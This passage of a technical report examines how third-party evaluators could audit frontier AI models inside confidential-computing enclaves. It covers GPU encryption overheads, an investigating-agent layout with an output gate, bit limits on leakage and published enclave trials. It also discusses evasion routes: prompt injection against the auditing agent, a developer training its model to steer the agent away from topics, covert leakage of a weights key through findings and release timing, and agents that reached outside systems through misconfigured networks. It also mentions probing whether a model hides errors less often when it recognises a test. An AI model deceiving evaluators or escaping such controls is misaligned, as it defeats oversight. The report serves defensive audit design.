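| H100 and H200, protected PCIe mode | 8 | Unencrypted | Shipped; the next section describes a test on eight H200s |
| B200 and B300 | 8 | Encrypted | Shipped; two confidential computing vendors have measured it |
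| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | In production; no known outside measurements |

### The price of encrypted links

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid's server with eight B200s. In raw transfers between four of the GPUs, encryption slowed direct copies by 11% to 12% when the copy engines did the work and by 18% when the GPU's computing units did. For operations that involve all four GPUs, the paper reports a 10% loss, but its own figures show larger ones. All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s (16%), and all-to-all exchange fell from 149 to 130 GB/s (13%). The delay for a small write to another GPU rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, which is a particular problem for expert parallelism because it sends many small messages.

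A running model loses less than this because it spends only part of its time communicating. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. They sent it 32 requests at a time, with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token replies, and took the median of five runs. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.5% with tensor parallelism over four GPUs. Over eight GPUs, it reduced throughput by 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. Repeating the runs was necessary because single runs at the same eight-GPU setting gave losses as different as 1.1% and 4.8%.

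In confidential mode, this model produced 96% to 97% as many tokens per second on four GPUs as on eight, so an evaluator could nearly double the output by running two copies on four GPUs each. This is probably because the model is small. Its 4-bit weights take up about 115 GB and would fit on a single B200, while the 8-bit subject model in the example needs at least six. The 3% figure is therefore encouraging but may not apply to a model that must be split across GPUs.

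NVIDIA's test of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on B300s comes closer. The loss was 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts and 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts. However, NVIDIA ran the ordinary server without symmetric memory, an option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. With it on, that server might have been faster and the measured loss larger.

### Short replies and long prompts

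On the eight B200s, the slowdown from confidential mode depended heavily on reply length. With 1,024-token prompts, confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4% for 256-token replies and 7.0% for 1,024-token replies. When 32 requests run at once, the time per request is roughly 32 × reply length ÷ tokens per second. By this estimate, a request with a 256-token reply took 5.6 seconds in confidential mode instead of 4.8. The increase stays between about 0.7 and 1.0 seconds for all reply lengths up to 2,048 tokens, if the five-run medians are used for the longest replies. Confidential mode therefore seems to add a nearly fixed delay to each request, which makes up a smaller share of the total time as replies get longer.

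Asad and Grunseid attribute this delay to the encrypted all-reduces while the model reads the prompt. If they are right, longer prompts should add more time, but in the same configuration 4,096-token prompts added only about 0.55 seconds, and 32,768-token prompts added nothing measurable. Their explanation better fits a different test, in which they ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs with overlapped scheduling and some CUDA graphs switched off. There, the extra time per request grew from about 0.75 seconds for 4,000-token prompts to 3.1 seconds for 32,000-token prompts. Perhaps encrypted prompt traffic causes a delay only when the software cannot do other work in the meantime.

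As the prompts grew, the losses rose from 9.0% to 14.5% in the four-GPU test but fell from 11.1% to 1.9% for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which ran on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism. Asad and Grunseid conclude that developers should prefer expert and data parallelism for long prompts. That is plausible because this layout removes the all-reduces from the attention layers, but the two runs also differ in the model, the number format and the number of GPUs. A developer should compare both layouts on its own model before changing one that works.

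An audit that asks thousands of short-answer questions in parallel would have a performance loss near the high end of these results. A few agents holding long conversations would probably lose less. Asad and Grunseid measured no loss with one to eight requests at a time and 2,048-token replies.

### Submissions, multicast and training

Submissions also took longer on eight GPUs than on one. Asad and Grunseid infer that submission time increases with the size of the partition, although they report only these two sizes. CUDA graphs are therefore even more important on eight GPUs.

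Confidential mode also blocks NVSwitch multicast, which lets a GPU send data once and have the switch copy it to several others. Routines that depend on multicast need another way to share their results. Asad and Grunseid had to adapt one such routine, which combines an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it, before SGLang could use it in confidential mode. A developer's private inference code may contain similar routines, which someone will have to find before the audit starts.

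The parties should also measure the speed between GPUs beforehand. When NVLink was disabled on Yin and Wang's machine, NCCL switched to an ordinary network protocol that carried about 10 megabytes a second, roughly 50,000 times slower than the encrypted NVLink connection. The model might still run at that speed, but too slowly for an audit.

An evaluator with white-box access may want to train the subject model further, and training requires more communication between GPUs than inference does. On eight B200s, a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model with tensor parallelism took 15.8 seconds with confidential computing and 13.95 seconds without it, a 13% slowdown. A mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid give the training slowdown as 10% to 13%, but this excludes a run with 8-bit arithmetic, which took 24% longer. They recommend training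 with 16-bit arithmetic, which was slightly faster than 8-bit for the 41-billion-parameter model even without confidential computing.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) studies data-parallel training across several protected GPUs, where every exchange of gradients must be encrypted and authenticated. It proposes changing how much gradient data the software collects before each exchange. An evaluator can adjust this setting without changing the model.

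### Crossing to a second server

The 8-bit subject model and 8-bit agent do not fit on one server with eight B200s, so some of their traffic would have to cross a network. AI clusters normally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads and writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. With NVIDIA's GPUDirect version, the card can reach GPU memory directly.

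Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so the network card cannot directly access the GPU's memory. The sending GPU has to pass its data to the CPU through an encrypted staging buffer, the CPU sends it over the network, and the receiving machine reverses the steps. Asad and Grunseid add that their confidential virtual machines could not use pinned memory, the fixed areas of main memory that fast network transfers usually rely on.

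This makes tensor parallelism between servers impractical. At 10 GB/s, the 512-megabyte result from the earlier example would take about 50 milliseconds to leave one GPU and another 50 to enter the next, plus network time. The same transfer takes about one millisecond over encrypted NVLink at 510 GB/s. Pipeline parallelism would need far less traffic, because only 16 kilobytes per new token would pass from the last layer on one server to the first layer on the other. Copies of that size take a few tens of microseconds, so a pipeline over two servers might generate replies at a reasonable speed, although processing a long prompt would still require a large transfer.

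These are estimates. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang measured traffic between servers, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a benchmark of a model running under confidential computing on more than one server.

An audit can also use two servers more easily by running the subject model on one and the agent on the other. If the agent only converses with the subject model, the servers exchange only text, usually a few kilobytes at a time. If the agent reads the subject model's activations, the servers would need to exchange much more data, unless software on the subject model's server analyses the activations and sends only the results.

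The parties would have to protect the connection themselves. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* places network connections between applications outside the protection of its confidential containers and calls for applications to set up their own secure channels.

The parties would also have more to verify before either releases a key, because two servers with eight GPUs each produce two quotes and 16 GPU reports. The two virtual machines must then verify each other. Otherwise the host operator could connect the subject model's server to one of the operator's own machines and read whatever the model sent. The relay and diversion attacks on attested TLS apply to this connection too, so checking the software's hash at each end is not enough.

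Trusted I/O could eventually restore direct transfers, but the trusted computing base would have to include the network card as well as the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must also be able to pass encrypted traffic through.

Vera Rubin might avoid the problem for some years. Seven of its 288 GB GPUs would hold the 8-bit pair, and all their traffic could stay on NVLink inside the rack. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA claims end-to-end encryption at up to 800 gigabits a second for connections beyond the rack. That equals 100 GB/s, about ten times a B200's rate through its staging buffer. But a fast encrypted network does not by itself let a network card read protected GPU memory. A developer whose model outgrows one rack should ask NVIDIA whether direct transfers between racks work in confidential mode.

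## Running an investigating agent beside the model

Once the hardware has room for two models, the parties have to decide how much of the subject model the agent may access, where the code it writes will run and what may leave the enclave. The closest published design comes from Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* and report a speed test of it on the platform of their confidential computing company, Tinfoil.

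In Pour Demain's design, the developer brings the weights and the software that runs them, and the evaluator brings a dataset and code. The evaluator's code can perform four operations on the model. Activation capture copies out the model's activations. Steering adds chosen numbers to them as the model writes, which can strengthen or weaken one of its tendencies. Expert-routing analysis records which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. Input gradients measure how strongly each part of the prompt affected a result. Further rules restrict the data that leaves and require it to be monitored.

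*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar combination, close to the "de facto white-box" access of Tlaie and Farrell. It rates the confidential hardware as ready for production, but describes the layer for accessing the model's internals as a design that still needs building and testing.

### A layout with five parts

Pour Demain's evaluator brings code that is already written. An investigating agent also needs somewhere to run and a program to carry out its requests, so a full layout could have five parts.

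| Part | Job | Who supplies it | What it may contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Answers messages | Developer | Instrumentation interface |
| Investigating agent | Chooses tests and interprets the results | Evaluator | Tool runner |
| Tool runner | Carries out the agent's requests and runs the code it writes | Evaluator | Agent, interface, output gate |
| Instrumentation interface | Performs agreed operations on the subject model and refuses all others | Both parties | Subject model, tool runner |
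| Output gate | Checks each finding against an agreed format and releases it | Both parties | Tool runner, outside world |

During the investigation, only the output gate is connected to the outside. It should be short enough for both parties to read in full. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on checking how other parties use their AI hardware, describes a similar component, a secure environment that discloses information only in a format agreed in advance.

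The parties also need a log, because nobody can watch the agent from outside. An enclave disables breakpoints, traces and counters, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, so the tool runner has to record every message, function call and program. The log contains both sides' secrets, so it has to stay encrypted, but the gate can release its hash. In the working paper, the party under inspection likewise keeps the evidence and hands over signed hashes, and the inspector can later demand that a random part of the evidence be examined in the secure environment. In an audit, this would let the parties settle a dispute about one finding without opening the whole log.

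### From hypothesis to finding

An evaluator may want to know whether the subject model behaves better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates frontier models, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

The agent first records in the log the hypothesis that the model hides accounting errors from its user, but does so less often when it recognises a test. It then writes 20 conversations that look like tests and 20 matching ones that look like ordinary office work. The tool runner sends all 40 through the interface. The model might hide the error in one of the 20 obvious tests and in seven of the 20 matching conversations.

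Next, the agent asks for an activation reading. It can use vLLM-Lens, the open-source vLLM add-on from the UK AI Security Institute that Pour Demain used in its test. The agent names the layers to read, and the tool returns the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The evaluator's software has already trained a probe inside the enclave on labelled examples. The probe turns these numbers into a score for how strongly the model represents its situation as a test.

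The interface should run the probe itself and give the agent only the score, because the score is much smaller than the activations it is computed from. If a layer is 8,000 numbers wide and each number takes two bytes, its activations for a 2,000-token conversation take up 32 megabytes. Returning only the score also hides the layer's width, which the agent could otherwise work out from the size of the data.

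If the scores are high in the obvious tests and low in the others, the hypothesis is more plausible, but the two sets of conversations may differ in some other way. To check, the agent can use steering to weaken the test signal in the obvious tests and run them again. If the model now hides the error in six of 20 conversations instead of one, the signal probably affects its behaviour. The agent should repeat the run with a random vector of the same strength, because any strong disturbance might make the model careless. According to Apollo Research, the alignment evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also used steering.

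The agent then fills in a form with a behaviour from an agreed list, a severity from 1 to 5, the rate (35%, from the seven of 20) and a confidence level. The gate checks that every entry is a permitted value and then releases the form. The evaluator gets the finding without a transcript, and the developer does not see the scenarios.

Some tools do not fit such a form easily. The example code on the PyPI page for *vLLM-lens* includes an activation oracle, a model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. An agent could learn more from a sentence than from a score, but the sentence could also contain more of the developer's secrets. The agent could receive the answers as long as they stay inside the enclave.

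### What reading activations costs

Pour Demain measured the speed of this kind of access with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. Confidential mode added 6.7% to the running time in normal serving and 33.4% with vLLM-Lens attached. With the tool attached, a confidential machine would finish 75 tests in the time an ordinary machine needs for 100.

McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute most of the difference to eager mode, which loses the most speed in confidential mode. vLLM-Lens uses hooks, small pieces of Python that copy out activations as each layer runs. A CUDA graph runs no Python when it replays, so vLLM-Lens has to turn graphs off and run the model in eager mode.

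To separate the two causes, the paper also gives a result for vLLM in eager mode without the tool. GLM-5.1's percentages appear in brackets beside the times in seconds, so the times seem to be for another model, which the paper doesn't name.

| Software | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added time | Added time, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
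| vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM-Lens in eager mode | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Eager mode alone accounts for nearly all of the slowdown, which supports their explanation, at least for the unnamed model. Attaching the tool causes a larger slowdown that has little to do with confidential mode. In the table, a run with the tool takes 3.5 times as long on the ordinary machine and 4.4 times as long on the confidential one.

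*vLLM-Lens*, the post that introduced the tool, reports a much smaller slowdown, about 20% compared with plain vLLM on an ordinary GPU. That test collected 1,000 completions and let vLLM process many at once, so each command to the GPU served many conversations. An evaluator who runs many investigations in parallel can probably expect a slowdown closer to 20% than to the figures in the table.

The 6.7% figure for normal serving is a weak basis for planning, because McCann-Sayles and Verma don't state how many requests ran at once or how often Pour Demain repeated the test. Two weeks later, Tinfoil published much higher figures for vLLM on Hopper and Blackwell machines in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). Confidential mode lengthened the time between tokens by about 30% on busy machines and by over 100% with few simultaneous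 requests, as in a single investigation. Submitting an operation took about twice as long in confidential mode on Hopper and 3.5 times as long on Blackwell, so vLLM-Lens may lose more speed on the newer GPUs.

McCann-Sayles and Verma propose keeping only the layers with hooks in eager mode and running the rest as graphs, but leave this as future work. An evaluator could avoid much of the slowdown without that change. Writing a 500-token reply takes about 500 passes through the model, whereas reading the activations of a finished transcript takes one. The agent could hold its conversations with graphs on and send only the interesting transcripts for an activation reading. The tool's documentation has an example of this kind of request, which generates a single new token. This would not work for steering, because the hooks have to act while the model is writing.

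Pour Demain tested only part of its design. The released version of vLLM-Lens works with the residual stream, so it would need further programming to analyse expert routing or compute input gradients. Tinfoil's account also mentions no investigating agent, and no one appears to have published a trial with an agent on the same protected machine as the model.

### One virtual machine or several

All five parts could run in one confidential virtual machine. The parties would then check only one processor quote, and the agent could reach the subject model without using a network.

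Only the operating system separates programs in the same virtual machine, and the agent's code could spend days probing the operating system for flaws. A program that took it over could read the weights through the GPU driver or rewrite the log. The evaluator is also exposed, because inference code with the same privileges could read the agent's prompt and unused tests.

If the agent and the subject model run in separate virtual machines, the processor encrypts each machine's memory under a different key. An agent that took over its own virtual machine would still have to go through the interface to reach the subject model. The interface should run on the subject model's side, so that raw activations never reach the agent. The evaluator still has to check the subject model's virtual machine for ways out, since every test passes through that machine.

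The two machines have to attest each other and encrypt their messages, but this takes little time. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that handles both attestation and encryption for a model on an H100 with an Intel TDX processor. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the time added to each request was a single-digit percentage of the time the GPU spent on it. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports an overhead of less than 1% with a 32-billion-parameter model and prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Both systems connect a user to a model, but the percentage overhead should be no higher for an agent that sends long transcripts to a larger model.

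Separating the agent from the model is harder in hardware than in software. Protected PCIe mode cannot divide a server's GPUs, so an agent with its own large model would need a second server. Yin and Wang could not get GPU programs to run on a divided Blackwell server.

The tool runner and the output gate don't need a GPU, so each can have its own small confidential virtual machine. This seems well worth the trouble for the tool runner, because if it shared a machine with the agent, the code the agent writes would run next to the agent's weights, which may belong to a third company.

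The subject model's server should also have no other users during the audit. vLLM combines requests from different conversations in one pass through the model, and vLLM-Lens uses software to track which activations belong to which request. A tracking error could expose one user's activations to another. If all the requests come from the same agent, the error would only corrupt some evidence.

### Programs nobody has read

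Attestation can cover much of the agent. The software image can contain hashes of the agent's weights, prompt, tool list, and limits on time and number of requests, and abort startup if anything differs. The evaluator may keep the prompt secret and give the developer only its hash. The developer then cannot judge the prompt, but it can detect a later change and insist on a check if a dispute arises.

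None of this determines the programs the agent will write. The same model with the same prompt writes different code on different runs, because it picks its tokens partly at random and responds to the subject model's outputs.

The strictest response is to approve every program before it runs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which each side could approve or deny every computation. This is manageable for a benchmark with a few scripts, but an agent that writes 40 programs in each of 30 investigations produces 1,200. At ten minutes per program, one reviewer would need 200 hours, or 25 working days, which exceeds the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice. Even in audits with fixed code, Trask and colleagues name code review and legal agreements, rather than computing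 speed, as the main bottleneck. The reviewer would also learn the tests, so the developer's staff could not do the job. The parties would have to hire someone neutral or trust another AI system inside the enclave.

A second approach lets the agent call only approved functions. Existing tools come fairly close. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026), by two IBM researchers, presents a plug-in whose configuration file sets which of a model's internal states a program can work with. The parties could agree on that file and include its hash in the measurements. Adding a new kind of hook to vLLM-Lens requires changing the source code. Its developers mention that coding agents can do this fairly easily, so the enclave has to prevent the investigating agent from accessing the tool's files.

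Approved functions can still leak information about the model if the agent is free to choose what it passes to them. Thousands of permitted activation readings could together reveal parts of the model. The interface therefore needs to limit the number of calls and the form of the answers. Allowing only approved functions also prevents the agent from running analyses that nobody thought of beforehand, although finding the unexpected is the main reason to use an agent.

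The third approach doesn't restrict the code, only how much it can output. If all the programs together can release at most a few hundred bits, the developer doesn't need to read any of them. But this cap does not protect the evidence, because a faulty or hostile program could alter the log or the subject model's replies, and the gate would pass on a false finding as long as it had the right format.

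For most audits, combining the second and third approaches seems best. The agent may write any code in a sandbox with no network access, but that code can reach the subject model only through an interface of approved functions, and its results can leave only through the gate. The parties then need to review the sandbox, the interface and the gate once, before the audit.

### A prototype with signed plans

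*Auditor in a box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a working prototype that limits both the agent's steps and its output. An open-source language model runs in an enclave on Tinfoil's platform and carries out a plan that both parties have signed. Each step is either Python code that both have approved word for word or a prompt for a named open model. The parties then send in their private data, encrypted.

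In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The first step checks the company's prompt against the agreed policy and stops the process if the prompt goes beyond it. The model then classifies the messages. The last steps search the result for personal information, apply a minimum group size of three and release the totals. For other uses, ordinary code could limit the output to one yes-or-no answer, whatever the model writes.

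The companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, requires new signatures from both parties for any change of scope, so an investigating agent would have to stop and wait for them whenever it found something unexpected. For open-ended questions, the post suggests instead that a human evaluator work inside the AI company from time to time, find out what is worth asking and turn each question into a plan that might release one bit a week. This would be useful for monitoring a practice over a long period, but the evaluator would first need broad access to the company.

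The model in the enclave is also vulnerable to prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the data it reads. Because the model is openly available, an attacker can rehearse on a private copy until the attack works. *Auditor in a box* proposes picking one of several models at random when the run starts, and argues that an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. That is true only if the attacker must succeed on the first attempt. An injection that works on one of five models has a 20% chance of working in each run, and an 89% chance of working at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The random choice therefore needs a strict limit on runs or a penalty for failed attempts. The post also suggests that each party add its own secret injection filter that can only read the data and return a very short answer.

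In an audit of a frontier model, the subject model's replies could contain a prompt injection. A developer that knows which agent the evaluator uses could train the model to write text that steers the agent away from a topic. Separate virtual machines don't help against this, because the agent has to read the replies. A closed agent would be harder to train against, but a reader points out in a comment under the post that a model one side doesn't trust could make a false accusation as a prearranged signal for something else it has seen. The reader suggests using five models from five independent suppliers, with a gate that passes on only what a majority agrees on.

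The prototype is at an early stage, according to its makers. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, and a restart may delete the plans. No opponent with a real interest in breaking the prototype has tried to do so.

### What a cap on output allows

A cap on one run means little unless the parties also limit the number of runs. If someone can distinguish K different outcomes of a run, then R runs can reveal at most

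Total information = R × log₂ K bits

A yes-or-no answer has two outcomes, so it carries one bit. If a run can also fail, a program could crash on purpose as a signal, which makes three outcomes and up to 1.58 bits.

The form from the earlier example lists 64 behaviours, five severities, 21 possible rates (in steps of five percentage points) and three confidence levels. That makes 64 × 5 × 21 × 3 = 20,160 combinations, or 14.3 bits per finding.

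| Output of each run | Bits per run | Total after 40 runs | Total after 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 5 bytes | 125 bytes |
| Yes, no or failure | 1.58 | 8 bytes | 198 bytes |
| 20 findings on the form | 286 | 1.4 kilobytes | 36 kilobytes |
| A 100-kilobyte report | 800,000 | 4 megabytes | 100 megabytes |

Even the largest total in the table is only one ten-thousandth the size of a terabyte of weights, but sixteen runs that each return a yes or no can identify a layer's width among 65,536 possible values if each run halves the range.

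The most dangerous small secret is the key that decrypts the weights. It has only 256 bits, so a program that obtained it could hide it in a single run's 20 findings. Anyone with a copy of the encrypted weights, which the host operator may well have, could then decrypt them. The subject model's virtual machine should therefore erase the key once the weights have loaded, and the agent's virtual machine should never have it.

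The timing of releases also adds to the total. If the gate released each finding as soon as the agent submitted it, an observer who could time the release to the second within a one-hour window would gain up to 11.8 more bits (log₂ 3,600), nearly as much as the form carries. The gate should send a message of fixed length at a fixed time, and fill it with blank entries if the agent found nothing.

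These totals are upper limits, and an honest agent will reveal far less about anything other than its findings. The parties can enforce the limit on runs through their key services. They should set one budget for the whole audit and count failed runs against it.

### Keeping the agent inside

All these limits assume that the output gate is the only way out, and confidential computing does not ensure this. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure a whole system. In several evaluations in 2026, AI agents reached outside systems through misconfigured networks. Attestation would not have caught such a mistake if both parties had approved the faulty configuration, because the hashes would have matched.

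An enclave also needs a network connection at startup to fetch the keys and check certificates. The software has to close those connections before the agent begins, and it can extend a runtime register to record that it did. Models that share an inference server may be able to influence one another, so the agent and the subject model should run on separate inference servers, even if they share a machine.

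The parties therefore need to design and test isolation separately from encryption and attestation. They could first run a test with a public model in place of the developer's. They would put a marked file next to the model's weights, instruct the agent to get the file out by any means, and monitor the network from outside the enclave. The developer should release the key to the real weights only after the agent has failed to get the file out.

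## Trials with real models and private tests

Apart from Pour Demain's speed test, the published evidence on AI evaluations inside enclaves comes from three trials. All three used fixed sets of prompts and no investigating agent. Only the latest involved a model and tests that their owners wanted to keep secret.

### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested the whole procedure with public substitutes for a confidential model and confidential test data. OpenMined supplied the software, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic used GPT-2, an open model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, instead of one of its own models. The institute contributed five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology problems.

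OpenMined's program PySyft lets one organisation run code on another's data without receiving the data. In the trial, each side kept its asset on its own server, along with a mock file in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock files and submitted it with rules on inputs, outputs and running conditions. Both sides read and signed the code. Their servers then sent the real files, encrypted, to a protected machine with an AMD processor and an H100 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Only the researcher received the result, and the machine shut down afterwards.

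With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues conclude that future work should concentrate on the half hour people spent reaching agreement. The test had a tiny model answer five questions, so computing was almost certain to take a small share of the time, though the conclusion may still be right. The 28 minutes also exclude the time each organisation needed for internal approvals before the call. The team listed this time as one of the things to assess but published no figure for it.

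The trial lacked some protections. The researcher could see GPT-2's entire architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real audit. OpenMined hoped to solve this with deferred execution, in which the researcher describes operations on the model and the enclave carries them out later. The test code could import any outside Python package, so its safety depended on how carefully both sides read the code. The team warned that on a larger cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model.

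Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website. An icon would save time, but someone would still have to decide which hashes should make it appear.

### Attestable Audits without a GPU

The 2024 procedure gave its result to one researcher. *Attestable Audits*, by four computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, describes a procedure meant to let outsiders check a result and confirm that the model they are using is the one that passed. Each of its three steps runs in a freshly started enclave.

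1. Preparation. The developer sends its encrypted model M to the enclave. The enclave makes a smaller copy M_q by storing the weights in fewer bits, signs the hashes of both versions and returns the copy encrypted. The developer can skip this step if the full model fits in the audit enclave.

2. Audit. The developer sends the model, and the evaluator sends its test code and data. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox and publishes a single result R in a public log, with an attestation linking R to the hashes of the model and the tests.

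3. Use. A customer sends a prompt p to an enclave that has loaded the model and compared its hash with the log. If the hashes differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise, the customer receives the answer x and a signature that binds together

H(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

A developer could submit a better-behaved model for audit than the one it sells. The third step addresses this problem, which the other two trials do not address. But the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves too, which would slow every query, not only those in the audit.

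The preparation step is less convincing. The paper treats an audit of M_q as a valid approximation of an audit of M, but the step's attestation proves only that M_q came from M, not how much the rounding changed the model's behaviour. In the audit step, the text says that the attestation covers R, but the pseudocode leaves R out of the signed values. This is probably a slip, but if software followed the pseudocode, someone could publish a genuine attestation beside an invented score.

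The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits per parameter. It used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of enclave, with four processor cores and no GPU. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages from chatbot users). For comparison, the researchers ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary machines and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

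| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary machine with four cores. It cost 2.2 times as much because the researchers had to rent a machine twice the size to give the host its own cores.

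The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the prices in the table give a ratio of about 48 (5.80 ÷ 0.12). The 21.7 figure matches the ordinary four-core machine (2.61 ÷ 0.12), though the paper's discussion of costs applies it to processors in general. Either way, most of the expense comes from working without a GPU. The researchers expected a confidential GPU to cut the overhead to perhaps fivefold, and single-GPU measurements published since suggest it would be much lower than that.

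With 500 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points, so the three results for the 4-bit model agree about as well as expected. The GPU's higher score is harder to interpret because the table may compare scores counted in two different ways. In the text, the enclave's accuracy is 57.4% when unreadable answers don't count, and a figure of 54.6% also appears for the GPU. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% correspond to 12 and 13 replies. These numbers are good evidence that an enclave doesn't distort a benchmark, but not much evidence about Llama's safety, since fewer than 2% of the ToxicChat prompts tried to trick the model into misbehaving.

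An investigating agent could not work at this speed. A 500-token reply would take four and a half minutes, and a conversation with 30 replies would take more than two hours.

Amazon also designs the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud, so it could break the enclave without colluding with anyone. The paper suggests repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to expose them. That risk didn't matter in their own trial because the model and the tests were public.

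### Gemini against unpublished prompts

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both sides had real secrets. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations, one by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and a later one by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

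AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark's first full version, which covers 12 categories of hazard. The prompts for the pilot came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They included requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and violent crime. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

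Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation from the enclave and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions. With a standard interface, they can skip this step.
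5. Each party uploads its code and its secret files.
6. Each party reads the other's code, with some passages blacked out, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to the recipients they have chosen.

The blacked-out passages are the main addition to the 2024 procedure. A tool called syft-restrict can confirm that a hidden passage uses only functions from an approved list, without showing the passage to the evaluator. This works because inference code consists largely of calls to open-source libraries such as PyTorch. For example, one such call adds two arrays of numbers. Anyone can look up what it does, and it sends nothing over a network. The developer's secret is which calls its model makes and in what order.

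Hidden code that passes this check cannot open a network connection, but it can still use arithmetic to hide information in a permitted output. A developer's hidden code could encode an evaluator's prompt in the model's next reply, and the developer could recover the prompt if it received that reply. The pilot blocked this route because only AVERI could decrypt the replies. Hidden test code could likewise encode the model's weights in the results. Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's list to exclude any function that could leak the developer's secrets, but they don't explain how to recognise one. A limit on the output would still be necessary.

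### What the pilot protected

The pilot ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and a single 80 GB H100. Google's model-serving program exchanged data with the test software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same computer without using a network.

The check on hidden code did not cover all of Google's inference software. Gemini depends on proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have been too much work for the project. Some of the code was therefore neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, which accepted it. The inference software has to handle the prompts in readable form, so their secrecy depended partly on code that AVERI could not check. The prompts were supposed to travel through local sockets, but these would not by themselves stop a program from opening another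 connection. The paper describes no test of whether the serving program could do so.

The pilot fell short of its own design in two other ways. In the design, anyone can rebuild each layer of software above the chip maker's firmware and compare hashes. The operating system image Google supplied has public source code, and outsiders have validated its build process, but each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. In the design, each party also verifies the attestation for itself. In the pilot, a Google service signed and verified it, even though the prompts had to be kept from Google.

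Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the model and the tests both stay private. Given the limitations in the technical paper, this claim is too strong for the tests. It is easier to accept for the model's weights, but the pilot did not test it rigorously, because the weights never left Google's cloud and the evaluator received only text.

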